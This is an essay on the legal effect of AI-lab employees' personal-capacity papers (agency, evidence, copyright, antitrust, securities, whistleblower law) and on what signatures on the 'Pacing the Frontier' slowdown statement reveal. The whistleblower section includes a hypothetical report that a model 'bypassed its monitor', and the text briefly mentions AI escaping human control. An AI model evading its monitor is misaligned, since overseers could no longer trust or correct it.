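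The letter helps to explain this pattern. It asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public after those channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the *New York Times* on the signatories' claim that OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements to keep workers quiet. Such agreements can bind people after they leave, which may be why two of the former employees stayed anonymous. OpenAI replied that it considered rigorous debate crucial and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

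Anonymity works fairly well for a letter like this one. Readers have to take the organisers' word that four of the signatories work at OpenAI, but they can judge the requests without knowing who those people are. A research paper needs somebody who can explain how an experiment worked and correct mistakes, so a paper with only anonymous authors would be hard to trust. A paper with several named authors could still state that two employees of AI developers contributed and asked not to be named. Even this could expose them, because a company may have only a handful of people who work on a narrow topic, and a manager could quickly guess who contributed.

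## Whether the law treats the paper as the employer's

A company that keeps an employee's name off a paper may fear that a court will treat the paper as the company's own. Whether a court would do so depends on what someone wants to use the paper for. The paper will almost never bind the employer, but a claimant can often use it as evidence, and several other areas of law give the employer's lawyers reasons to intervene before publication. The rules below come mainly from US law because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies. They are general rules, not legal advice, and no court appears to have applied them to a cross-lab safety paper.

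### Whether a paper can oblige the employer

US courts often take the rules on who can bind a company from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. An employee has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the company has told or shown her, that it wants her to act for it. A manager with a hardware budget has actual authority to order chips. But a researcher's permission to publish doesn't let her decide when the company will stop training a model.

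Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably but wrongly thought that an employee could act for the company. The outsider's belief must come from something the company did, such as giving the employee a title or letting him negotiate. The employee can't create the authority just by claiming it. English law has the same limit. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), the House of Lords refused to hold a shipping company to a three-year charter after its chartering manager falsely said that head office had approved it.

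A personal-capacity line therefore works well against a claim of apparent authority. Someone who has read that Jakub Pachocki does not speak for OpenAI can't reasonably believe that he does. Even without the line, the claim would normally fail because the paper contains no promise. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a promise shows an intention to act in a specified way, in a way the other person can fairly understand as a commitment. "Developers should pause" is an opinion about what developers ought to do.

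A company can bind itself by a public announcement that offers something in return for an act, but a policy paper makes no such offer. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English court made a company pay £100 to a woman who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The company had advertised that it would pay that sum to anyone who did so, and that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious.

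The question is harder to decide when an author is senior, because the company chose the job title that impresses outsiders. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), a case about a pension allegedly promised by a company's president, a US appeals court explained that a president can usually bind the company in its ordinary business but not to extraordinary deals. A chief scientist presumably has less power than a president. Hiring researchers is part of a chief scientist's ordinary business, but halting the company's main product line would almost certainly need the chief executive or the board. German law gives some titles more force. A company there can register a senior employee as a *Prokurist*, and private limits on that person's power to make deals generally don't affect outsiders, though a claimant would still need to find a promise.

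Founders may have a lot of power over a company without being able to commit it alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share, so Jack Clark, one of the seven, shares control of those votes. However, shareholders vote on matters such as electing directors, and they don't sign contracts for the company. A separate trust generally elects the majority of Anthropic's board. If Clark wanted Anthropic to promise a pause, he would have to persuade other people.

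Promoting a paper written in a personal capacity does little to make it the company's. A company can ratify an unauthorised act only if the person acted, or claimed to act, on its behalf, and authors who write in a personal capacity claim the opposite. But a claimant could rely on what the company adds in its own name. If OpenAI announced a paper with the words "we will follow these recommendations", a claimant would quote the announcement and could ignore the paper.

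A company can also make one person's statements an official source of company news. In 2013 Tesla told investors in a regulatory filing that they could find company news on Elon Musk's Twitter account. In 2018 Musk posted that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged him with fraud and Tesla with failing to control his posts. Each paid $20 million to settle. If an AI company told the public to read its scientists' papers to learn the company's plans, the disclaimers in those papers would protect it much less.

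### Whether a claimant can use the paper as evidence

US courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(D) nevertheless allows a party to offer a statement by the opposing side's employee "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed", even if the employer did not authorise it. The committee that drafted the rule explained that requiring authorisation had usually kept out damaging statements, because few employers hire people to make them.

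In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an appeals court applied the rule to an employee's note about something he had not seen. The employee kept one of the wolf research centre's wolves, Sophie, at his home. After a child was hurt in his garden, he left a note for the centre's president saying that Sophie had bitten a child. The court held that the note was admissible against the centre because keeping Sophie was part of his job and the rule does not require first-hand knowledge.

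The leading decisions concern notes, memos and conversations at work, so applying them to a research article takes some inference, but the rule has no exception for published articles. Chan and colleagues discuss the automation of AI research, which is the main research goal of OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. A claimant suing OpenAI in federal court could probably offer the paper against the company as Pachocki's statement. This would be harder if the paper's subject were unrelated to the employee's job, as with a paper on bioweapons by an OpenAI accountant.

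A personal-capacity line probably makes little difference under this test, because the test depends on the subject of the statement and the author's job, not on whom the author claimed to speak for. The line matters more under two neighbouring parts of the rule, which cover statements by people the company authorised to speak and statements the company has adopted. A company that announces its agreement with a paper risks adopting it, even if the paper includes a personal-capacity line.

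The disclaimer that authors need not accept every claim may help an employer more than the one about personal capacity. If a paper has 22 authors and none of them vouches for all of it, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nobody has shown that Pachocki made the disputed statement. A claimant would reply that people who sign a text make it their own. The outcome is hard to predict and might depend on drafts or emails that show who wrote what.

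When rivals write a paper together, a statement by Clark can be admitted under the rule against Anthropic, his employer, but his signature doesn't make the paper admissible against OpenAI. The rule also doesn't cover an author who publishes after leaving the company. Even when the rule applies, the judge can exclude a paper that would unfairly prejudice the jury. An admitted paper isn't conclusive, because the company can call other experts and the jury can give a hedged sentence little weight.

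Claimants may not need the rule if they use a paper only to show that a company knew about a risk. They aren't then offering it to prove that the risk was real, so the hearsay ban does not apply. Under the agency *Restatement*, courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employee knows if the knowledge is material to her duties. This makes a safety researcher's paper more useful against her employer than a physicist's opinion, even if the physicist is more famous.

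California's state courts, which matter here because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, apply a narrower rule. Section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code covers an employee's statement only if the company authorised the employee to speak about the subject. Courts can infer that authority from high rank, as a California appeals court did with executives' remarks in *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America* (1997). A personal-capacity line could therefore help keep a junior researcher's paper out of a state trial, but it would probably help less with a chief scientist's. In England, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 stopped civil courts from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay, and judges in most EU countries are free to decide how much weight to give evidence. Lawyers in those countries would argue mainly about how much weight the paper deserves.

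### Ownership and confidentiality

An employer may own a paper it never endorsed. Under the US Copyright Act, a company counts as the author of anything an employee writes within the scope of her job, unless they have signed an agreement that says otherwise. Courts ask whether she does this kind of work for the company, whether she did it largely during working hours and at work, and whether she meant at least partly to serve the company. Writing at home doesn't by itself rule out company ownership. In *Miller v. CP Chemicals* (1992), a court gave an employer the rights to software that a laboratory supervisor had written largely in his own time, because the software served his job. The same reasoning may apply to a safety researcher's paper on AI safety.

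If OpenAI, Anthropic and a professor each own a share of the copyright in a joint paper, US law lets any of them give a journal non-exclusive permission to publish without asking the others, but requires them to share any profits. UK law requires every owner's consent, so one company could block publication. English courts can also divide ownership of a text between an employee and an employer. In *Stephenson Jordan & Harrison v MacDonald & Evans* (1952), the Court of Appeal decided that an employee owned the copyright in the public lectures in his book, while his employer owned the copyright in a section he had written for a client assignment.

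Confidentiality duties come from employment contracts and trade-secret law, and they also apply in the author's free time. An employee who describes a secret architecture "in a personal capacity" has still disclosed it. The personal-capacity disclaimer can't authorize a co-author at a rival company to see it either.

### Rivals who propose a slowdown together

Competition law is a particular worry for cross-lab papers because their authors work for competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to slow AI research might violate it, even if the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

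Regulators have pursued agreements about the pace of research before. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those agreements made the products worse for the public, while a pause on dangerous models might make people safer. However, Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development". Companies can seek an exemption, but they would have to prove that the agreement has benefits that consumers share.

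A paper that asks governments to impose a slowdown is much safer. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), US competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. This protection doesn't always cover lobbying a private body whose rules governments adopt. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The Supreme Court held that the steel pipe makers could face liability, even though many states routinely turned the code into law.

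This is another possible reason why Chan and colleagues ask governments for a slowdown instead of asking their own employers to agree to one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did call for voluntary cooperation between companies in September, but he wanted the US government to give them a legal waiver, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* The waiver would presumably be from competition law.

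A recommendation by individual employees isn't an agreement between their companies, but a company can face antitrust action even without an agreement. The chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, explained on a 2004 call with analysts how the company would raise prices if its only rival cooperated. The US Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. "We will delay our next model if the others do" sounds similar, so a lawyer would object to it much more than to "governments should set a limit". The lawyer would also want to know what the co-authors told one another about release dates while drafting.

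### Misleading statements about risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars companies that develop the most capable models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation for the larger developers.

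SB 53's ban covers the developer's own statements, so it probably doesn't cover a paper that an employee writes in a personal capacity. It is more likely to cover an official research paper. A lawyer may therefore want to delete a reassuring sentence such as "our safeguards prevent this attack" from an official paper, even though a communications officer would like it. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can face penalties for breaking it. The framework can therefore bind the company in a way that its employees' papers can't, although the company may amend the framework if it publishes its reasons.

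Securities law raises a related question about who made a statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that under the main US rule against securities fraud, the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. The Court treated attribution as strong evidence, so a personal-capacity line helps the employer argue that it did not make the statement. Heavy editing weakens that argument, and a company that decides both what a paper contains and whether it appears begins to look like the maker.

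An employee's paper can also make the company's own statements look incomplete. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the commentary site The State of AI argued that the company would have to either describe the risk in its researchers' terms, giving claimants a useful document, or play the risk down while its head of alignment science contradicted it under his own name. Anthropic mostly disclosed the risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the organisation share the concern. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the filing downplays the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine.

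A company doesn't have to report every disagreement among its staff. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court imagined a company that says it believes it is obeying the law after six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer doubted it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if he turned out to be right. By analogy, a company could probably omit a junior researcher's pessimistic paper, but claiming confidence in its safeguards while its head of alignment research publicly disagreed would be much riskier.

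John Coffee of Columbia Law School told Hindustan Times that disclosure limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud once the SEC has signed off on it. The protection comes from having warned investors, not from the SEC agreeing with the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's filing states that no regulator has approved the shares or judged the prospectus accurate. Staff who speak openly about danger may even help limit this liability, because a company that repeats their warnings has less to hide. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, notes that the filing also lists the company's safety positions as a political risk, which a lawyer who reads an employee's call for regulation has to consider as well.

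### Anthropic's quiet period

Under Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not make written offers in an initial public offering until it has filed a prospectus with a price range, and may not complete sales until the SEC declares the filing effective (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026). The SEC reads "offer" broadly enough to cover positive remarks about how fast a company or its industry is growing. These restrictions last until 25 days after the offering, but companies can continue to communicate about their products and operations, according to Securities Lawyer 101.

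The term "quiet period" is therefore misleading, and it doesn't appear in the SEC's rules (Fortune, 2011). Companies still take the risk seriously. In 2004 Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy*, which published it after Google had filed to go public, and Google had to add it to its prospectus. SpaceX was less careful in 2026. The Information reports that its offering website linked to a video interview with its chief financial officer.

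The risk that Chan and colleagues' paper would count as an offer of shares looks low, because it doesn't mention Anthropic's shares and came out through a university. Its warning that AI might escape human control also seems unlikely to attract investors, though an eager one might take its suggestion that AI progress could become ten times faster as good news about the industry. A company would face more risk if it promoted the paper to investors.

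In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. The announcement gave no price or number of shares and stressed that it was not an offer. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the joint paper, whose authors include Clark and Anton Korinek, followed on 28 September. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that in October Clark told an audience of economists, bankers and lawmakers in Bangkok that the singularity, by which he meant the point where technology outstrips its makers, had already begun.

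Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, with the price range still blank. When a columnist asked about its contents, the company declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). The same rules may have contributed to its silence on the September paper, though nobody has reported that.

Trading began on 19 November. Eleven days later, still within the 25 days, Amodei published a second essay about slowing down. He announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to impose waiting periods on every leading developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A lawyer would find that reassuring, because an executive who repeats the prospectus tells investors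 little that is new.

The quiet period did not stop Anthropic's founders from talking about AI risk. Its effect on other staff is less clear, because Anthropic does not appear to have published instructions to them about speech. The documented restrictions concern their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results, and that most must schedule later sales well in advance. One purpose of this scheduling is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. If they do, more researchers will know things that could move the share price, and reviewers will have another reason to check their papers. EU law has no equally broad ban on early offers and focuses on keeping advertisements consistent with the prospectus.

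### What limits the employer

Most private employees in the US work "at will", so a company can dismiss them over a paper unless a specific law protects them. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't help, because it restrains only the government. In the UK, an employee who has worked for long enough can challenge the dismissal as unfair at a tribunal.

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law to somebody who can deal with it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but the law does not list a journal's readers among the permitted recipients.

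Courts read whistleblower laws' lists of permitted recipients literally. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors told a newspaper about weaknesses in Boeing's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. They relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover leaks to the press. Anthropic's stock-market listing brings its staff under the Act, but the decision applies in California's federal courts too. Trade-secret law similarly gives an employee immunity if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not if she posts it online.

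The content of a policy paper is an equally serious obstacle to whistleblower protection. The statement "governments should prepare for automated research" may concern a much greater risk than a report that "this model bypassed its monitor on Tuesday and my manager told me to ignore it", but only the report describes a specific danger. English courts require a protected disclosure to contain enough specific facts to show a danger or wrongdoing, so a paper of general recommendations could fail there too. UK law and the EU's Whistleblower Directive sometimes protect disclosures to the public, for example when official reports have led to no action or the danger is imminent. A researcher in Paris who published evidence of a breach of EU law would therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco, but the law in either place might not protect a researcher who published an opinion about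 future policy.

Labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, though it generally excludes managers. It less readily protects criticism of the employer's product. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their television station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. Safety researchers who complain that their own workload is unsafe have a better case than those who argue that the company's models endanger the world.

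California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's supreme court read "political activities" to include supporting a cause. A researcher could argue that a paper asking governments to regulate AI is political activity, which seems a more promising argument than whistleblowing. Her employer would answer that it was controlling her work or protecting its secrets, not controlling her politics. The personal-capacity line might help her more here than anywhere else, because it supports her claim that the paper was not part of her job.

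Other rules limit what a company can make people sign. An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board decided that employers could not even offer most departing employees severance in exchange for broad promises of silence, although later boards often reverse such decisions. In 2024, after press reports about its non-disparagement terms, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them. These limits make it harder to silence a critic completely, but they do not require a company to approve a paper, so a researcher who wants to publish with her employer's name and permission still has to ask for them.

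### One sentence under different names

Suppose a document contains the sentence "developers should pause if safeguards fail". The table gives the likely effect in the US, assuming the company hasn't promised a pause elsewhere.

| Who stands behind the sentence | Duty on the company | Use as evidence against the company in a federal court |
|---|---|---|
| A professor with no company post | None | Only for limited purposes, such as showing that the risk was widely known |
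| A junior safety researcher, in a personal capacity | None | Probably admissible, but with little weight |
| A chief scientist, in a personal capacity | None | Probably admissible, with more weight, and useful to show what the company knew |
| A senior employee who endorses the paper without writing it | None | Probably admissible if the subject belongs to the person's job |
| Company researchers, in an official research paper | None, because it is still a recommendation | Probably admissible |
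| A chief scientist, in a paper that the company publicly agrees with | None from the paper, but regulators could challenge the company's announcement if it is misleading | Admissible, because the company has adopted it |
| The company, in its safety framework | Little with "should"; with "we will pause", California could seek a penalty for a breach | Admissible as the company's own statement |
| The company, in its prospectus | No duty to pause, but investors could sue over a misleading claim | Admissible as the company's own statement |
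| The company, in a signed contract | Little with "should"; with "we will pause", the other party could sue | Admissible as the company's own statement |

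## What a signature tells a reader about the author and the employer

When OpenAI's chief scientist signs a cross-lab paper, most readers want to know whether OpenAI agrees with him. His signature can be evidence that it does, even though it doesn't legally bind anyone. The less likely he would have been to sign if OpenAI disagreed, the stronger that evidence is.

### When a signature is informative

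In economics, signalling means revealing something about yourself through an action that would be too burdensome if it were untrue. The usual example is a university degree. Even if the course taught nothing useful, an employer could infer something about a graduate's ability from the degree, as long as less able students found the course harder to finish. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applies the idea to policymakers, who send a credible signal when they make a pledge and will suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they break it.

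An employee who signs a call to slow down AI may suffer for it at work. Her manager might pass her over for promotion, and colleagues whose project she wants governments to pause may resent her. If the company dismisses her, she may lose shares that she would have received by staying. Her signature affects the value of the shares she already owns far less, because one more name barely changes the chance of a slowdown. A cynic would face the same risks but gain less from signing, because only a believer cares whether the slowdown happens. The greater the risks, the more likely it is that the people who sign mean it.

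An employer that permits the signature also risks lawsuits, awkward questions from journalists, and having to tell investors what a slowdown would do to sales. But permitting it makes the company look open-minded and may help it hire researchers who care about safety. A company that expects these benefits to outweigh the risks may let employees sign a paper supporting a policy the company opposes.

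### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company supports a policy. If it does, there is a 60% chance that its senior scientist signs a paper in favour. If it doesn't, the scientist still signs 30% of the time. These numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, divides the probability of a signature with company support by the probability of a signature of either kind:

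(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The signature raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 46%, so the company still probably doesn't support the policy. Now suppose that the company reviews papers strictly, and the scientist can sign only 5% of the time when it doesn't support the policy:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

| Chance that the scientist signs without company support | Estimate after a signature | Estimate after no signature |
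|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 20% |
| 5% | 84% | 15% |

The same signature is now much better evidence about the company, although nothing about the scientist or the paper has changed. Readers usually don't know which row of the table applies, because the big developers don't publish their review procedures. A reader who thinks both rows are equally likely should estimate about 60%.

Strict review also makes a signature weaker evidence of the scientist's own opinion, because the scientist signs only what the employer has accepted. A company that likes a policy may also encourage its staff to sign. Suppose that half of its scientists agree with the policy and that, without encouragement, 80% of those who agree and 10% of those who disagree would sign. The chance that a signer agrees is then 89%. If the chief executive asks everybody to sign, and 40% of those who disagree do so, the chance falls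 to 67%.

Additional signatures from the same company are weaker evidence than signatures from people who decided independently, because colleagues hear the same arguments, talk to one another and answer to the same reviewers. In the first version of the example, two scientists who decided independently would raise the estimate to 63%, and ten would raise it above 99%. If one reviewer approved all ten signatures together, the last nine might add almost nothing.

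### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. According to the statement's website, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, there is "a real risk" that AI develops too fast for people to understand or control, and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

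They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each participant does better by refusing, whatever the others do. The tools would presumably let each company check that its rivals had slowed down too.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the researcher Andrew Trask's rough calculations of how many staff signed. The table shows them next to the counts from the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day.

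| Employer | Signatories in akrolsmir's copy | Signatories counted by Trask | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | – | – | – |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn relies on what people write about themselves, and Trask counted signatories by searching the web page for company names, which can count someone twice if their entry reads, for example, "Google DeepMind, Google". The Google figure is less reliable still. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 looks like the staff of DeepMind alone, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. The true share for Google as a whole is therefore far below 1.9%.

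Even if the percentages were exact, they wouldn't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's, because an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and several other co-founders signed, and the company had published research in June that pointed to a need for the same tools. OpenAI's staff also had some cover, from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and their chief research officer, Mark Chen.

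The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg also said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Zhao's signature is therefore good evidence of his own opinion but not of Meta's.

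#### What the signatories disagreed about

When akrolsmir copied the list, 70 signatories had added comments, which the website labels as personal and not necessarily any company's view. Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

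The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes that signing doesn't mean agreement. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, draws the opposite lesson, calling the consensus striking because the companies are such bitter rivals. Both have a point, since the signatories broadly agree that somebody should build the tools, but not on when to use them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI isn't sure that automated research is the right thing to pace, and says only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

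The letter's wording made its list of signatories possible. Thezvi praises the organisers for asking for preparation rather than action, for writing "pace" where earlier letters had "pause", and for leaving out the full extent of the danger. He thinks a stronger text would have lost important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, calls the letter soft-pedalling and is "sure" that the companies' communications teams fought over the wording. He offers no evidence for this, though it would fit what happened to papers at Google. A softer text attracts more signatures, but each is weaker evidence that the signer supports the cause, because people who doubt it can sign too.

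Some of the comments are more informative than the signatures. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, writes under his own name that he worries "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. A communications department is unlikely to have asked for that sentence, and it could annoy his managers, so he probably means it.

However, a signal can be distorted before it reaches its audience. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal works only if the community interprets it as intended. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* says that Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, explained his signature by citing two tests of AI hacking, but Dawn Song of Meta made that comment. Sutskever's own comment, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, calls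 for unprecedented measures but warns that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

#### The companies' own endorsements

Once the statement was public, Anthropic and OpenAI both responded as companies. Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." OpenAI wrote, in the response thezvi reproduces, that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it, and that OpenAI hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Thezvi and The Next Web both describe this as an endorsement. OpenAI does accept the main idea, but unlike Anthropic, it doesn't say that it supports the petition.

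Anthropic has said what it thinks of the request, so its employees' signatures add nothing to what readers know about the company's view. The signatures are also now weaker evidence about the employees, since it takes little courage to sign a statement that your employer has publicly supported. Willison, a software developer and blogger, later counted 1,324 signatories, 190 more than in akrolsmir's copy. Those who signed after the endorsements took less of a risk than earlier signatories.

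Neither company promised in these responses to slow down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that "they could just stop", and other critics suspected that big companies want rules that keep out smaller competitors, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the endorsements do the companies no harm and may even help them. The experts in Nolan's article reply that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. Sinofsky's objection has some force against a chief executive, who could at least delay a model, but not against an engineer, for whom signing may be one of the few things she can do short of resigning.

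### Helen Toner's paper and Sam Altman's response

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already shown in 2023 that a company may react very differently when an insider publishes something critical. That October, Helen Toner, who was CSET's director of strategy and sat on OpenAI's board, published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET with two co-authors. The paper is about how governments and companies can use costly signals to show their intentions, and it acknowledges that such signals can confuse some audiences.

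The paper used AI companies as examples. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, it criticised the excitement around OpenAI's ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that this may have set off, and praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude. By waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic gave up a lead it couldn't recover later, which the authors counted as a costly signal that it didn't want to cut corners.

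Altman's side of the dispute comes mainly from an email that the *New York Times* saw and Futurism quotes. He had met Toner and told her the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a leak of users' data. He didn't feel they agreed about the damage, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". The *Times* also reported that he tried to remove her from the board (recounted in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*).

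In November the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and Toner left. That December she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI, but she wouldn't discuss the details (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 she was more direct, saying that after the paper appeared Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024). She also said that all four directors who dismissed him had concluded, after years of similar behaviour, that they couldn't believe what he told them. On her account, then, the conflict over the paper worsened a distrust that already existed. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. According to The Decoder, a source cited by the *New Yorker* says that Altman played board members off against one another.

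Neither account disputes that Altman objected to the paper. They differ on whether he was honest when he then tried to remove Toner, and the email can't settle that because it is about the damage, not what he told the other directors.

A reader of the paper in October 2023 could have learned a lot about Toner but very little about OpenAI. She had criticised a company she helped govern and praised its rival, which was bound to cause her trouble, so she probably meant it. But the reader would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI regretted how it had released ChatGPT. Altman worried that regulators might conclude this, which was reasonable because a director knows more about a company than most of its critics do. But if companies treated every paper by a director as their own, academics who study AI companies could hardly sit on their boards. OpenAI now seems more accepting of directors speaking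 for themselves, as Paul Christiano argues for a slowdown in his own name while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### How to read a missing name

The dispute also shows why a missing name is hard to interpret. An insider who has seen what happened to Toner may keep quiet about a policy they strongly support. When nobody from a company signs a paper, its reviewers may have refused permission, its staff may have declined to sign, or the organisers may never have asked. Only a refusal by the reviewers is direct evidence of what the company wants.

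A missing signature is weaker evidence if the scientist may never have been asked to sign. In the earlier example with lax review, it lowers the estimated probability that the company supports the policy from 30% to 20%. If there was only a 50% chance that anybody asked the scientist, the estimate falls only to 26%, and if the chance was 10%, it hardly changes. A missing name can be strong evidence against company support if everyone knows about the paper and signing is easy. If supporters sign 95% of the time, the estimate falls to 3%.

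In "Pacing the Frontier", thezvi describes Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, as the only company that is "conspicuously missing", but doesn't say why. The organisers may not have contacted anyone there before publication. However, the website went on collecting signatures afterwards and let people sign anonymously, so xAI staff had a chance to join, which makes reluctance or fear of the employer a more plausible explanation. Anonymous entries still print the company's name, so the first signature from xAI would have drawn attention to the company and perhaps started a search for the signatory. The lack of xAI signatures doesn't show that Musk opposes all coordination. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he had backed a proposal for an international body to set standards for new models.

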